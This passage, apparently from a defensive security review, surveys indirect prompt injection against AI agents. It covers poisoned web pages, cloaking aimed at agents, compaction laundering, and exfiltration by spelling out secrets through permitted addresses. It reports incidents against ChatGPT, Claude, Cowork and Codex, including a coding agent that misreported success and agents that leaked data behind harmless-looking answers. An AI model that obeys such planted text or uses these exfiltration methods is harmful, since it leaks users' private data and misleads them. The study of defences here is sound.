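| Structured snapshot from a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Failed runs therefore explain little of the difference. Khodayari and colleagues attribute it to plain text's lack of cues, such as tags and styling that reveal a hidden passage. Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8.0% of the injections in plain text. Plain text may be riskier than these figures suggest, because extraction removes injections in headers and comments before the model can read them. If the sample included some of those, the rate among injections that reached the model was above 3.9%. In six runs, the model flagged the injection but followed it anyway.

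Keeping the HTML also carries a risk. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025) tested two models on pages with hidden instructions, giving them both the full code and the visible text. The instructions changed the summaries of 41 out of 140 pages with Llama 4 Scout and 22 out of 140 with Gemma 9B. In 31 of the 41 cases and 13 of the 22, the instructions were in metadata, comments or scripts, which a simple extractor would have dropped. Extraction therefore removes instructions hidden in some places, but makes those hidden elsewhere look more legitimate.

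Rule-based cleaning can target the remaining places. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) planted instructions in 6,200 invented social-media pages and measured how often open-weight models obeyed them. One defence stripped hidden elements and risky attributes from the HTML. Another, Unicode normalisation, removed characters that take up no space on the screen and replaced lookalike letters. The last column adds a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage.

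| Hiding place | No defence | HTML cleaning | Unicode normalisation | All defences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text of images | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
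| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each kind of cleaning worked only on the parts of the page it covered. About half the pages carried the instruction visibly, which probably explains many of the attacks that still succeeded after the defences. Visible instructions made up 49% of those attacks. Cleaning and normalising together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

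### Text that people see and the model does not

Extraction can also mislead a model when the document contains no instruction. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. A council might well publish its collection calendar in one of these formats. Li placed marked text throughout test files and checked which of it the extractors returned. At least one extractor returned text that a reader wouldn't see in 19 kinds of location, and at least one dropped visible text in 12.

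The dropped locations include footers, which appeared in 56% of the real Word documents in Li's sample. A notice in a footer that collections stop over Christmas could be lost without any sign that text was missing. Display rules cause another kind of error. Excel can store 1,000,000 in a cell and show it as $1,000, and six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000.

Li turned such differences into five attacks and tried each ten times on eight chat assistants and coding agents. An attack succeeded if the system adopted the attacker's reading without mentioning a discrepancy. Overall, 64% of attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 22% against Google's Antigravity to 100% against Gemini. A sanitizer that looks for instructions would find none in these files.

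Converting documents to images and using a model that can read them would avoid many of the errors, at roughly 100 times the cost. Li's defence, Prism, uses the file's rules to work out what text Office would display, and passes only that text to the model. This takes about half a millisecond per document when the rules are enough to determine what is displayed.

### Link previews

Many assistants fetch a preview as soon as a link appears in the conversation. The preview often includes the page's title and metadata description, so it can deliver text that a simple extractor would leave out.

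*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested a small agent built on qwen2.5:7b, a model with seven billion parameters. The user always asked the agent to summarize a web page. Text planted in the page's title, description, body or a link asked the agent to send a secret from its context to the attacker's server, either whole or in four fragments. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects. The researchers ran each of the 16 resulting combinations 30 times.

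The agent sent data to the attacker in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). The rate was 99% when the agent sent the secret whole and 77% when it had to split the secret up. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked harmless. The agent sent nothing to the attacker in 120 control runs with ordinary pages.

Lan and colleagues then tested defences against the simplest combination, with the planted text in the body and the secret in one piece:

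| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Blocking suspicious-looking addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Blocking addresses with words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Blocking random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

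The list of permitted domains gives the clearest result, because the agent tried to send the secret every time and failed every time. But the attacker's domain was not on the list. Lan and colleagues warn that an attacker could instead use a permitted site that has been compromised or has an open redirect.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. Both filters check a request after the model has written it, so they should not affect how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when something is monitoring it, but they describe nothing that would tell it about the filter. The example key in their paper would also pass, since its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its characters are, is about 3.85 bits per character, below the filter's threshold of 4.

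The researchers acknowledge that the setup favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context, the system prompt was minimal and the model is small by current standards. The 88% figure therefore shows how badly an unprotected preview can fail, but is not an estimate for current assistants.

### Hostile text in a browsing agent's report

In a multi-agent system, one agent often browses the web and reports to another that directs the work. The directing agent may trust this report, which acts as a summary, more than it would trust the page. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this setup in three open-source frameworks.

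Their hostile page imitated an error message about access. The browsing agent passed the error on as a report about its own task, and the system then tried to fix the problem by downloading and running the attacker's code. No agent had to recognise the page's text as a command, because solving errors was part of its job. The table shows how often the code ran:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
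|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report average attack success rates of 45% to 64% for the five systems, although simple averages of the AutoGen rows are between 67% and 77%. Ordinary prompt injections succeeded at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran such code when the user asked for it directly, but this did not protect the systems built on it. In AutoGen, replacing the page's text with a screenshot lowered the average success rate to between 27% and 36%.

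The relay also lost information that could have stopped the attack. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the directing agent, which then ordered it to run the code.

These models date from 2024, and Triedman and colleagues tested no defences. Current models would probably fall for this particular page less often. A browsing agent restricted to a fixed set of answers could not have passed on the error message.

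### What survives an agent's own summaries

An agent that works for long enough fills its context window. The software running the agent then has a model summarise the conversation, and the agent continues from the summary. This step is called compaction. A page the agent read hours earlier can affect later work through that summary.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the summarising components of nine open-source coding agents on staged conversations. Five of them flatten the conversation into one block of text, in which only written labels show who said what. With these five, planted text appeared in the summary as the user's instruction in 87% to 100% of trials. This never happened with the other four, which keep the speaker in a separate field. The planted text often survived there too, but the summary attributed it to a document. Dabirsiaghi, who works for the security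 company Pixee, found that checking the summary's claims about the user against the user's actual messages caught 77% of the false claims.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that summarising models usually flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged planted data. The study tested Progent, the rule-based defence described earlier, and had it write new rules for each of the user's requests. In one test, the user had stated which account to pay the rent to, and a notice from the attacker gave a different one. When Progent worked from a leading model's summary, its rules permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. When it worked from the user's own words, its rules never permitted this.

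Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let L be the chance that a system accepts a detail from a genuine record and A the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. For any system that judges by the text alone,

L − A ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far genuine and forged texts differ. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With a distance of 0.3, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 65% of forgeries. If the attacker copies the genuine format perfectly, the system must accept both equally often. Their remedy is to keep the user's messages unchanged and write the rules only from those, while the agent continues to read the summary.

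### Removing text by its origin

An intermediary can avoid this limit if it has information about who wrote each part of a page. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) uses the page's structure to find parts such as advertisements, comments and reviews, and replaces them with labelled placeholders. The agent never reads the masked text, so clever wording gives an attacker no advantage. But the agent also can't compare customer reviews if they are masked, and masking would not help with the council page if the attacker had altered the council's own notice.

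Masking and the deletion of hidden elements remove attacks in the places they cover. Extraction, previews and free-text summaries remove some attacks by accident and mostly reformat the rest:

| Step | What it removes | What can still get through | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text extraction | comments, metadata, image descriptions | visible instructions and text hidden by styling | tables, footers and signs that text was hidden |
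| Deleting hidden elements and characters | most text hidden by styling | visible instructions and false facts | hidden text with a legitimate use, such as speaker notes |
| Link preview | text beyond the length limit | instructions in titles and descriptions | most of the page |
| Free-text summary | formatting and some instructions | false facts and reworded instructions | exact wording, warnings and the source of a claim |
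| Masking by origin | everything in the masked parts | attacks in trusted parts | reviews and comments |

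## Measurements of hostile content on the web and in search indexes

Several groups have searched the real web for instructions aimed at AI systems. Benchmarks cannot measure how often agents encounter hostile pages, because researchers plant the attacks themselves.

### What the scans found

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count, searching about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample held 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, individual websites). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, by collecting known examples and swapping in synonyms.

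The search produced 27,860 matches. The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends with a page. They reviewed the rest by hand, partly in groups, to remove tutorials and news articles that merely quoted such phrases. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about 8 per million) across 285 hosts.

Site operators wrote 81% of these injections, and commenters and other users wrote less than 2%. However, text that an intruder added to a hacked site would probably count as the operator's. At least 5,408 of the injections were in headers, which a text extractor normally drops.

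To study what the injections were for, the researchers added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. Some of the 15,387 injections had more than one purpose:

| Purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by demanding nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 20.1% |
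| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The first row includes 157 destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Together with the attempted thefts, they make up about 1.1% of the total, and some were probably jokes.

Google published a study of the same archive in April 2026, using several monthly editions of two to three billion pages each. Google searched for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and had people check the results. It found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-ranking tricks, attempts to keep agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. It judged that most malicious examples came from individual site authors running experiments or playing pranks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025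 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the category's size and its share of all injections are unknown.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a much larger malicious share in March 2026. It used data from the company's own security monitoring and described 12 cases in detail, but did not say how many pages it had examined or how many injections it had found. Demands for irrelevant output made up 28.6% of the injections, data destruction 14.2%, attempts to get past AI content moderation 9.5%, promotion of malicious sites in search results 8.1%, and unauthorised payments 6.2%. The last four total 38%. The 9.5% for content moderation comes from the article's text. Its chart gives 5.5%, but the chart's slices add up to nearly 100% only with the text's figure.

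The gap between 1.1% and 38% partly reflects different definitions. Palo Alto Networks rates an injection by what its text instructs an AI to do, so a one-line command to delete a database counts as critical even if nobody expected it to work. Security telemetry may also contain more criminal sites than a general archive does. In one clearly criminal case from the company's data, a page selling supposed military glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it, although the company knows of no confirmed success against such a reviewer.

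Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, examines two campaigns but doesn't estimate how common they are. In the first, an attacker invented a Python library and built a documentation page for it, with hidden text telling agents to resolve an error by buying a $3 licence. Zscaler gave 26 models a payment tool with no spending limit, and four of them paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so they aren't evidence that any agent was deceived.

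The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for models to treat the fake site as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the genuine one. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was supplied with other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

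The company reports overlap, so adding up their examples would count some twice, such as a fake running-shoe shop that both Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler list. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten verified injections from live sites, which the company found by searching its telemetry for stock phrases.

Searching for known phrases misses attacks that avoid them, such as the imitation office rules that got past detectors in tests by Nasr and colleagues. It also gives a skewed view of what attackers write. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found directly told the model to abandon its task, but many of their search phrases describe that kind of instruction. They acknowledge that their method can also miss disguised text, text in other languages and instructions inside images. Common Crawl leaves out most social media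 and pages that require a login. Their figures are therefore a minimum.

### Cloaking aimed at agents

The scans also miss sites that send a harmless page to Common Crawl's crawler and a hostile one to an agent. Web requests normally include a User-Agent header that identifies the software making the request. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) logged the requests that AI search services sent to test sites. OpenAI's fetcher identified itself as ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's as Claude-User, so a site can send either one a different page with a single rule. The fetcher of xAI, which makes the Grok models, used the headers of an ordinary browser and connected from more than a thousand networks.

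Websites can recognise an agent even when it disguises its header. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six web agents visit their test sites. By combining network data, headers and browser characteristics, they could distinguish all six from human visitors and from one another. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect.

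In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) tested cloaking on a small scale. His site showed people ordinary software documentation but told agents to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded with all three models he tested in the coding tool Cursor. Those models are now old, and a test of one page in one tool is weak evidence of how often cloaking works. But his design also shows known crawlers the harmless page, so a large archive could contain thousands of such sites without any visible injection.

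### What cloaking does to a cache

A site can vary its reply to live fetches by time, network or region. A shared stored copy prevents this because every user gets the same text. An attacker who wants to reach one person through the cache has to show the attack to everyone else who requests that page, which makes discovery more likely.

A personalised link can restore the attacker's control. Chen and colleagues found that the services treated addresses with different tags at the end as different pages. If a cache fetches missing pages live, an agent opening a link made for one user triggers a new request, and the site can answer with a page made for that user. A strict cache would refuse the link unless a crawler had already stored the page.

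A cache may also escape cloaking if its crawler does not look like an agent. Zychlinski's site would give Google's search crawler the harmless page, and a cache filled by that crawler would serve that page to agents. This protection lasts only until attackers learn which crawler fills the cache.

Once they know, they can send the hostile version to that crawler alone, and every agent that uses the cache then reads it. Chen and colleagues found that, in every completed trial, the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page fetched for another. A site could therefore serve the hostile text once and show the clean page to everyone afterwards, including investigators. This is the worst case in the earlier snapshot calculation, with all 1,000 agents exposed. Phishing sites have long done the reverse, hiding their hostile pages from security scanners.

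A provider could look for cloaking by fetching each page under two identities and comparing the copies, but many harmless pages would fail the comparison. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 8,800 addresses with both a simple program and a full browser. The page's main content was missing or mostly missing from 20.9% of the simple program's responses marked as successful, often because the site had sent an empty frame or a test for bots. Even when both copies had content, 17.3% of the simple program's copies lacked more than a tenth of the browser's sentences and figures. A provider would probably do better to raise an alarm only when the agent's copy contains sentences that the browser's does not.

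### How much protection delay gives

Delay helps only if someone discovers a hostile page before the cache serves it, so the length of the delay matters. Chen and colleagues measured it by asking about public values that change every few seconds or minutes, such as the length of a blockchain, and by changing their own test pages to see when the answers changed.

| Service | Typical age of a changing public value | When a changed test page reached answers |
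|---|---:|---:|
| Google | almost current | not tested |
| OpenAI | about 1 hour | from about 30 minutes |
| xAI | about 8 hours | a day or more |
| Anthropic | about 11 hours | a day or more |

These delays apply only to pages that the service has already stored. The researchers' test pages were new, so the services fetched them as soon as a question included their address.

Chen and colleagues did not test how soon a search finds a new page without being given its address. Zscaler shows the fake library's page at the top of the search results for the library's name, but no genuine pages compete for an invented name. The security company Tenable did get a test site into a search index, though its test belongs with the evidence on deployed reading models.

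Reading slightly older copies of pages would hardly protect an agent from the injections that scans have found. Khodayari and colleagues checked their 9,676 injected pages in the Internet Archive and found that 8,600 had already contained an injection three months earlier. If the other 1,076 pages all acquired theirs at an even rate during those three months, about 12 would have appeared each day, and an agent reading day-old copies would have avoided about 0.1% of the injected pages. Injections by an attacker who breaks into a site for only an hour would follow a quite different pattern, but a monthly archive will rarely capture them.

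Old copies also preserve injections that site owners have removed. By January 2026, the researchers could no longer find 1,583 of the 4,608 injections they had recorded in ordinary page elements. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched a changed test page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still reflected the old version.

### False content without instructions

A hostile page can mislead an AI agent without containing any instructions for a filter to remove. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a website for an invented designer that showed people a normal portfolio. AI tools instead received a page that gave no instructions but described her as dishonest and her projects as failures. Atlas and other tools repeated this account.

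The security company SPLX also created five fictional job candidates and asked Atlas to rank them. One candidate's site sent AI tools a résumé with grander job titles and more achievements than the one people saw. She scored 88 out of 100 and came first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people saw, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores stayed the same. SPLX published only one ranking for each version, but the difference is large.

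CommandSans filters out instructions to AI systems, so it would likely leave a false job title in place. A reading model limited to returning a score could still return 88. FIDES could label the résumé as untrusted and stop the agent from sending a job offer automatically, but the label would not correct the ranking. A cache would store whichever résumé its crawler received.

Zscaler's fake DeBank site combined both methods. It contained hidden instructions, and its metadata falsely named the genuine company as publisher. A filter that removed the instructions could leave the false metadata in place. A second source worked in Zscaler's test, where no model accepted the fake site when it also had the real one. None of the scans gives a rate for false content, because false statements have no characteristic wording to search for.

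### Cached against live retrieval

An agent that opened a million random pages from the archive Khodayari and colleagues scanned would encounter about 8 with a detectable injection. The sanitizer calculation assumed 100 injections per million tasks. Models in the summarising test followed 3.9% of the injections in plain text. At that rate, an agent would follow about one injection for every three million pages it opened, usually with no worse result than a spoiled answer. Attempts to steal data appeared on at most 10 of the 1.2 billion pages, or fewer than one in 100 million.

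Agents follow search results and links rather than opening pages at random, however, and an attacker can build a page for the exact error message that a coding agent is likely to look up. The scans are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous such a search is for an agent that can make payments.

At these rates, ordinary browsing would expose an agent to very few injections that a cache could block, and because the injections are old, delay would block almost none of them. A stronger case for cached retrieval would have to rest on refusing personalised links, blocking outgoing requests or scanning the stored copies more thoroughly. But caching also carries the risk that one cloaked page reaches every customer, and the scans could not measure that risk.

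A direct test would run the same queries live and through the cache, with the same main model, and open both copies of each page at the same time. Researchers would record how often each copy contained an injection or a false claim, what the agent did, and whether it completed the task. Chen and colleagues compared stored pages with current ones, and Zhang compared two ways of fetching the same address, but neither study counted injections.

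A random sample of pages would be impractical, because it would need about 12 million pages to include 100 with a detectable injection. The test would need to favour searches that attackers already target and include sites built to cloak, some against the live agent and others against the cache's crawler.

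## Deployed caches and address checks: what they stopped and what got through

OpenAI serves cached web content in Codex, its coding agent, to reduce exposure to injections on live pages, and in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode to stop private data from getting out. A cache suits the second aim better, because most of the injected pages that Khodayari and colleagues found had contained an injection for at least three months, long enough for a crawler to have copied it.

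### What OpenAI claims and what it disclaims

Codex has four web search modes, which OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file with comments in English, describes briefly:

| Mode | What Codex can reach |
|---|---|
| Disabled | nothing |
| Cached (the default) | results from an index that OpenAI maintains |
| Indexed | the outside web, but only through the search index |
| Live | the most recent content on the web |

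According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, cached mode reduces exposure to injections from "arbitrary live content", but developers should still treat the results as untrusted. Codex's default changes from cached to live search if a developer gives it full access to the computer, so the agents with the fewest other restrictions also lose the cache by default. For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI's *Web search* guide lists live search as the default and cached search as an option.

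Indexed mode, which arrived in June 2026, is closer to an address check than to a cache. According to Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search*, search queries run live, but Codex can open a page only if OpenAI's servers approve its address. Vaughan rates the injection risk of cached mode as minimal because, he says, OpenAI has sanitized the pages beforehand, but that claim does not appear in OpenAI's own documents.

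According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026), the company's staff may use only cached mode, a rule set by administrators that employees can't override. A separate policy covers network requests from the commands Codex runs. It allows certain domains automatically, blocks others, such as a public site for pasting text, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

ChatGPT's address check, by contrast, permits live requests. OpenAI says it compares exact addresses instead of keeping a list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect visitors to an attacker's server, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. If an independent crawler has never recorded the address, ChatGPT looks for another page or warns the user. The crawler has no access to conversations, so the addresses it records are unlikely to contain a particular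 user's data. OpenAI promises only that the check will prevent quiet leaks through the address. The page may still contain false information or harmful instructions.

Lockdown Mode is stricter. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says that in this mode ChatGPT browses only cached content, "so no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". The company calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning they hold however the model behaves.

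The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, is more cautious. It warns that an injection can still appear in a cached page or an uploaded file and affect the answer. Data might also leak through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Turning the mode on in ChatGPT does not change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Why the two directions come apart

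A crawler copies a page before the agent asks for it, so an attacker's text can reach the agent without the agent contacting the attacker's server. But sending data back to that server requires a request during the conversation, and a strict cache never sends one.

| How the agent reads | Requests that reach the website | Can the text contain an injection? |
|---|---|---|
| Live search | to any address | yes |
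| Address check | to recorded addresses | yes |
| Strict cache | none | yes |

The separation also requires that agents not influence when the crawler visits. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, which describes the cache-only search that Lockdown Mode can use, lists popularity among the factors that affect how often a page is refreshed. If an agent's attempts to open a page counted towards the page's popularity, an attacker could in principle learn something from when the crawler visits. OpenAI doesn't say whether they count, and such a leak would be slow and unreliable.

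Connected apps are a more practical route. Suppose an organisation lets ChatGPT edit shared documents. An injection in a cached page could make ChatGPT copy a phone number from the mailbox into a document that the attacker can read. No request goes to the attacker's website, so the cache does not stop the leak. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable actions that write data, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that a malicious actor would not see the result.

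### Spelling out a secret with permitted addresses

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, described in 2023 how an agent can leak a secret through its choice among permitted addresses. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, published on Embrace The Red, he reports that this method still works against the current check and that OpenAI's paper on the check discusses it.

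The attacker needs 36 pages that the crawler has indexed, one for each letter and digit. Injected instructions tell the model which page stands for which character, and the model opens the pages in the order that spells the secret. Rehberger points out that a larger blog probably has 36 indexed pages already, and that an attacker could extend the alphabet to thousands of pages.

A choice among 36 addresses carries at most log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits per request, by the same log₂ n rule as for restricted answers. A secret of ten letters and digits contains up to 10 × 5.17 = 51.7 bits, so sending it takes ten requests. With 4,096 addresses, each request carries up to 12 bits, and 51.7/12 ≈ 4.3, so five requests are enough. The attacker could give each of the 36 × 36 = 1,296 possible pairs of characters its own address, so that each request sends two characters. Without an address check, the model could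 put the whole secret in a single request.

Rehberger suggests two related remedies: keep each response in a cache for a few minutes, or bar the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Either way, the website receives at most one request for each address during that time. The table shows what happens when the secret is the password "bookkeeper":

| Rule | Attacker's addresses | Requests received | What the attacker learns |
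|---|---|---:|---|
| No check | composed by the model | 1 | bookkeeper |
| Recorded addresses only | 36, one per character | 10 | bookkeeper |
| Recorded addresses, no repeats | 36, one per character | 6 | b, o, k, e, p, r |
| Recorded addresses, no repeats | 1,296, one per pair | 5 | bookkeeper |
| Recorded addresses, no repeats | 360, one per character and position | 10 | bookkeeper |
| Strict cache | any number | 0 | nothing |

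The remedy removes repeated letters from the simplest version of the attack. It works unusually well on "bookkeeper". A random string of ten letters and digits has about 8.8 different characters on average, so it would lose only about one. An attacker with more pages can also avoid repeats altogether. Each page could stand for a pair of letters, and the five pairs in "bookkeeper" (bo, ok, ke, ep, er) all differ. Or each page could stand for a letter in a particular position, such as "e in sixth place", and would never be needed twice.

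A strict cache closes the channel completely because the website receives no requests, no matter how many of its pages the crawler has recorded. Codex's indexed mode leaves the channel open if Codex fetches approved pages from the websites themselves, as Vaughan's description suggests.

Limiting the number of requests to each site would help protect long secrets but not short ones. Three requests, each to one of 36 addresses, can distinguish 36³ = 46,656 cases, more than enough for a four-digit PIN. A single request can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the mailbox contains a letter from a hospital.

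An address check also has to cover every part of the product. Rehberger reports that OpenAI added the first version of its check in December 2023 but left it out of the macOS and iOS apps. He considers incomplete adoption a continuing risk, because some developers at the company may not know that the check exists. The reference monitor concept requires that the system always invoke the check, and a company can fail to meet this requirement even when the check itself works.

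### ZombieAgent

In 2025, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them, so that it could not add a user's data to the end of one. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company, got around this rule.

Babo put prepared addresses in an email, one for each character. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, ChatGPT read the email, found private data and opened the addresses that spelled it out. The requests came from OpenAI's servers before the user saw any answer. To preserve the order of the characters, Babo also made numbered versions of each address, as in the 360-address row of the table. The rule failed because it stopped the model from writing new addresses but let an attacker supply as many as needed.

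Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 and three days later submitted an improved version with a stated success rate of 100%. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it.

After the fix, an attacker has to get the addresses indexed before sending the email. That takes time and leaves a public trace, but it is possible. Tenable used links from Bing in a similar attack.

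Radware also showed why blocking requests is not enough. A file that the user shared with ChatGPT planted instructions in its memory, the store of facts it keeps between conversations. Before answering each later message, ChatGPT would read the attacker's email and leak data. In another test, the researchers altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

A strict cache would have stopped the leaks to the attacker's website, but it would not have corrected the medical history. Lockdown Mode doesn't change how memory works, so false information that enters memory could also affect later answers when that mode is on.

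### Links inside pages that Claude had fetched

Ayush Paul found a related flaw in the web-fetching tool of Anthropic's Claude chat app. Willison (2026) explains that Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. It could also follow links in pages it had already fetched.

Paul built a site in which each page linked to a further page for each letter. He presented it as a service that required the assistant to find its user's profile, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Claude had these details from its memories of past conversations, so the attack did not need access to a mailbox. Paul made the attack harder to notice by showing it only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

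Paul's server generated the possible next addresses, and Claude revealed the data by choosing among them, without composing any itself. In a nested set of links like this, each address can contain all the letters chosen so far, so no address repeats and the order of the letters is clear. Rehberger's short-lived cache would not have blocked this method.

OpenAI's crawler-based check would have been a greater obstacle. A separate page for every ten-letter sequence would require 26¹⁰ ≈ 141 trillion pages, far more than a crawler could record. But one- and two-letter sequences need only 26 + 676 = 702 pages. If the crawler recorded those, an attacker could go back to spelling the secret two letters at a time.

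The permission that Paul exploited was already public. In September 2025, Willison quoted Anthropic's rules for the developer version of the tool, which allowed it to fetch addresses found in earlier fetch results and warned of residual risk. After Paul's report in July 2026, Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it paid him no bounty. It has since stopped the tool from opening links found in fetched pages.

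Search results could still provide a smaller alphabet. If a search returned ten pages that the attacker controlled, each choice among them would carry log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and a ten-character secret would take 16 requests. This is a calculation rather than a reported attack, and an attacker would have to dominate the results for some query. The fix also makes the tool less convenient, because Claude can no longer follow a link from one documentation page to the next.

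### A file upload through an approved domain

Spelling out data is slow, but a carelessly written list of approved destinations can let out whole files at once. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, lets the code it runs contact only domains on a list. The list has to include Anthropic's API, through which software uses Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it.

Willison reports that in January 2026 the security company Prompt Armor showed how to exploit this entry. An attacker's file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list. Anthropic comments that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated".

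Rehberger had reported the same upload route in October 2025. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he has Claude save the user's last conversation to a file in its code-running environment and then upload the file to an attacker's account.

An address check like OpenAI's would not catch such a leak, because the upload address is public and the same for every customer. The stolen data is in the body of the request, and the attacker's key determines who receives it. An exact-address rule therefore suits requests that only read pages. If an agent can also upload data, the check has to cover what the request does and whose account it uses.

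Anthropic now treats putting a domain on such a list as granting every capability available there. To fix Cowork, it placed another proxy inside the product's virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. This proxy passes requests to the API only if they carry the session token Anthropic issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of other customers.

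Other companies have approved unsafe destinations too. Willison describes three cases:

- **Superhuman**, an email product, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store data from the address of a request.
- **Antigravity**, Google's coding tool, allowed a site that anyone can use to record incoming requests.
- **Salesforce** still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it themselves and received customers' data.

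In all three cases, the model put the private data into the address. A domain check approved these requests, but a check of the exact addresses would have blocked them.

The network policy that OpenAI published for its own staff also has a broad entry that automatically allows requests to every subdomain of openai.com. OpenAI ties Codex's own login to the company's workspace, but the published policy includes no check on keys that an injected command might use, though the company may have one elsewhere.

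### Cymulate's attack on Codex

*When a Web Search Becomes a Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026), from the security company Cymulate, describes an attack in which a web page caused harm without receiving any data through the search tool. The researchers put hidden instructions on a page that appeared in Codex's search results during routine coding work. Codex followed them and wrote a file into the project folder without asking the user. When the user next started Codex in that folder, Codex ran the planted file in place of a program it needed. The file ran outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's restrictions on files and network access did not apply.

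OpenAI closed the report in April 2026 as not reproducible, because a planted file did not run when the company tested the current version. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that they had reproduced the problem on three Windows computers, and said in May that it still existed. In its stated reason, OpenAI did not dispute that a search result could inject instructions.

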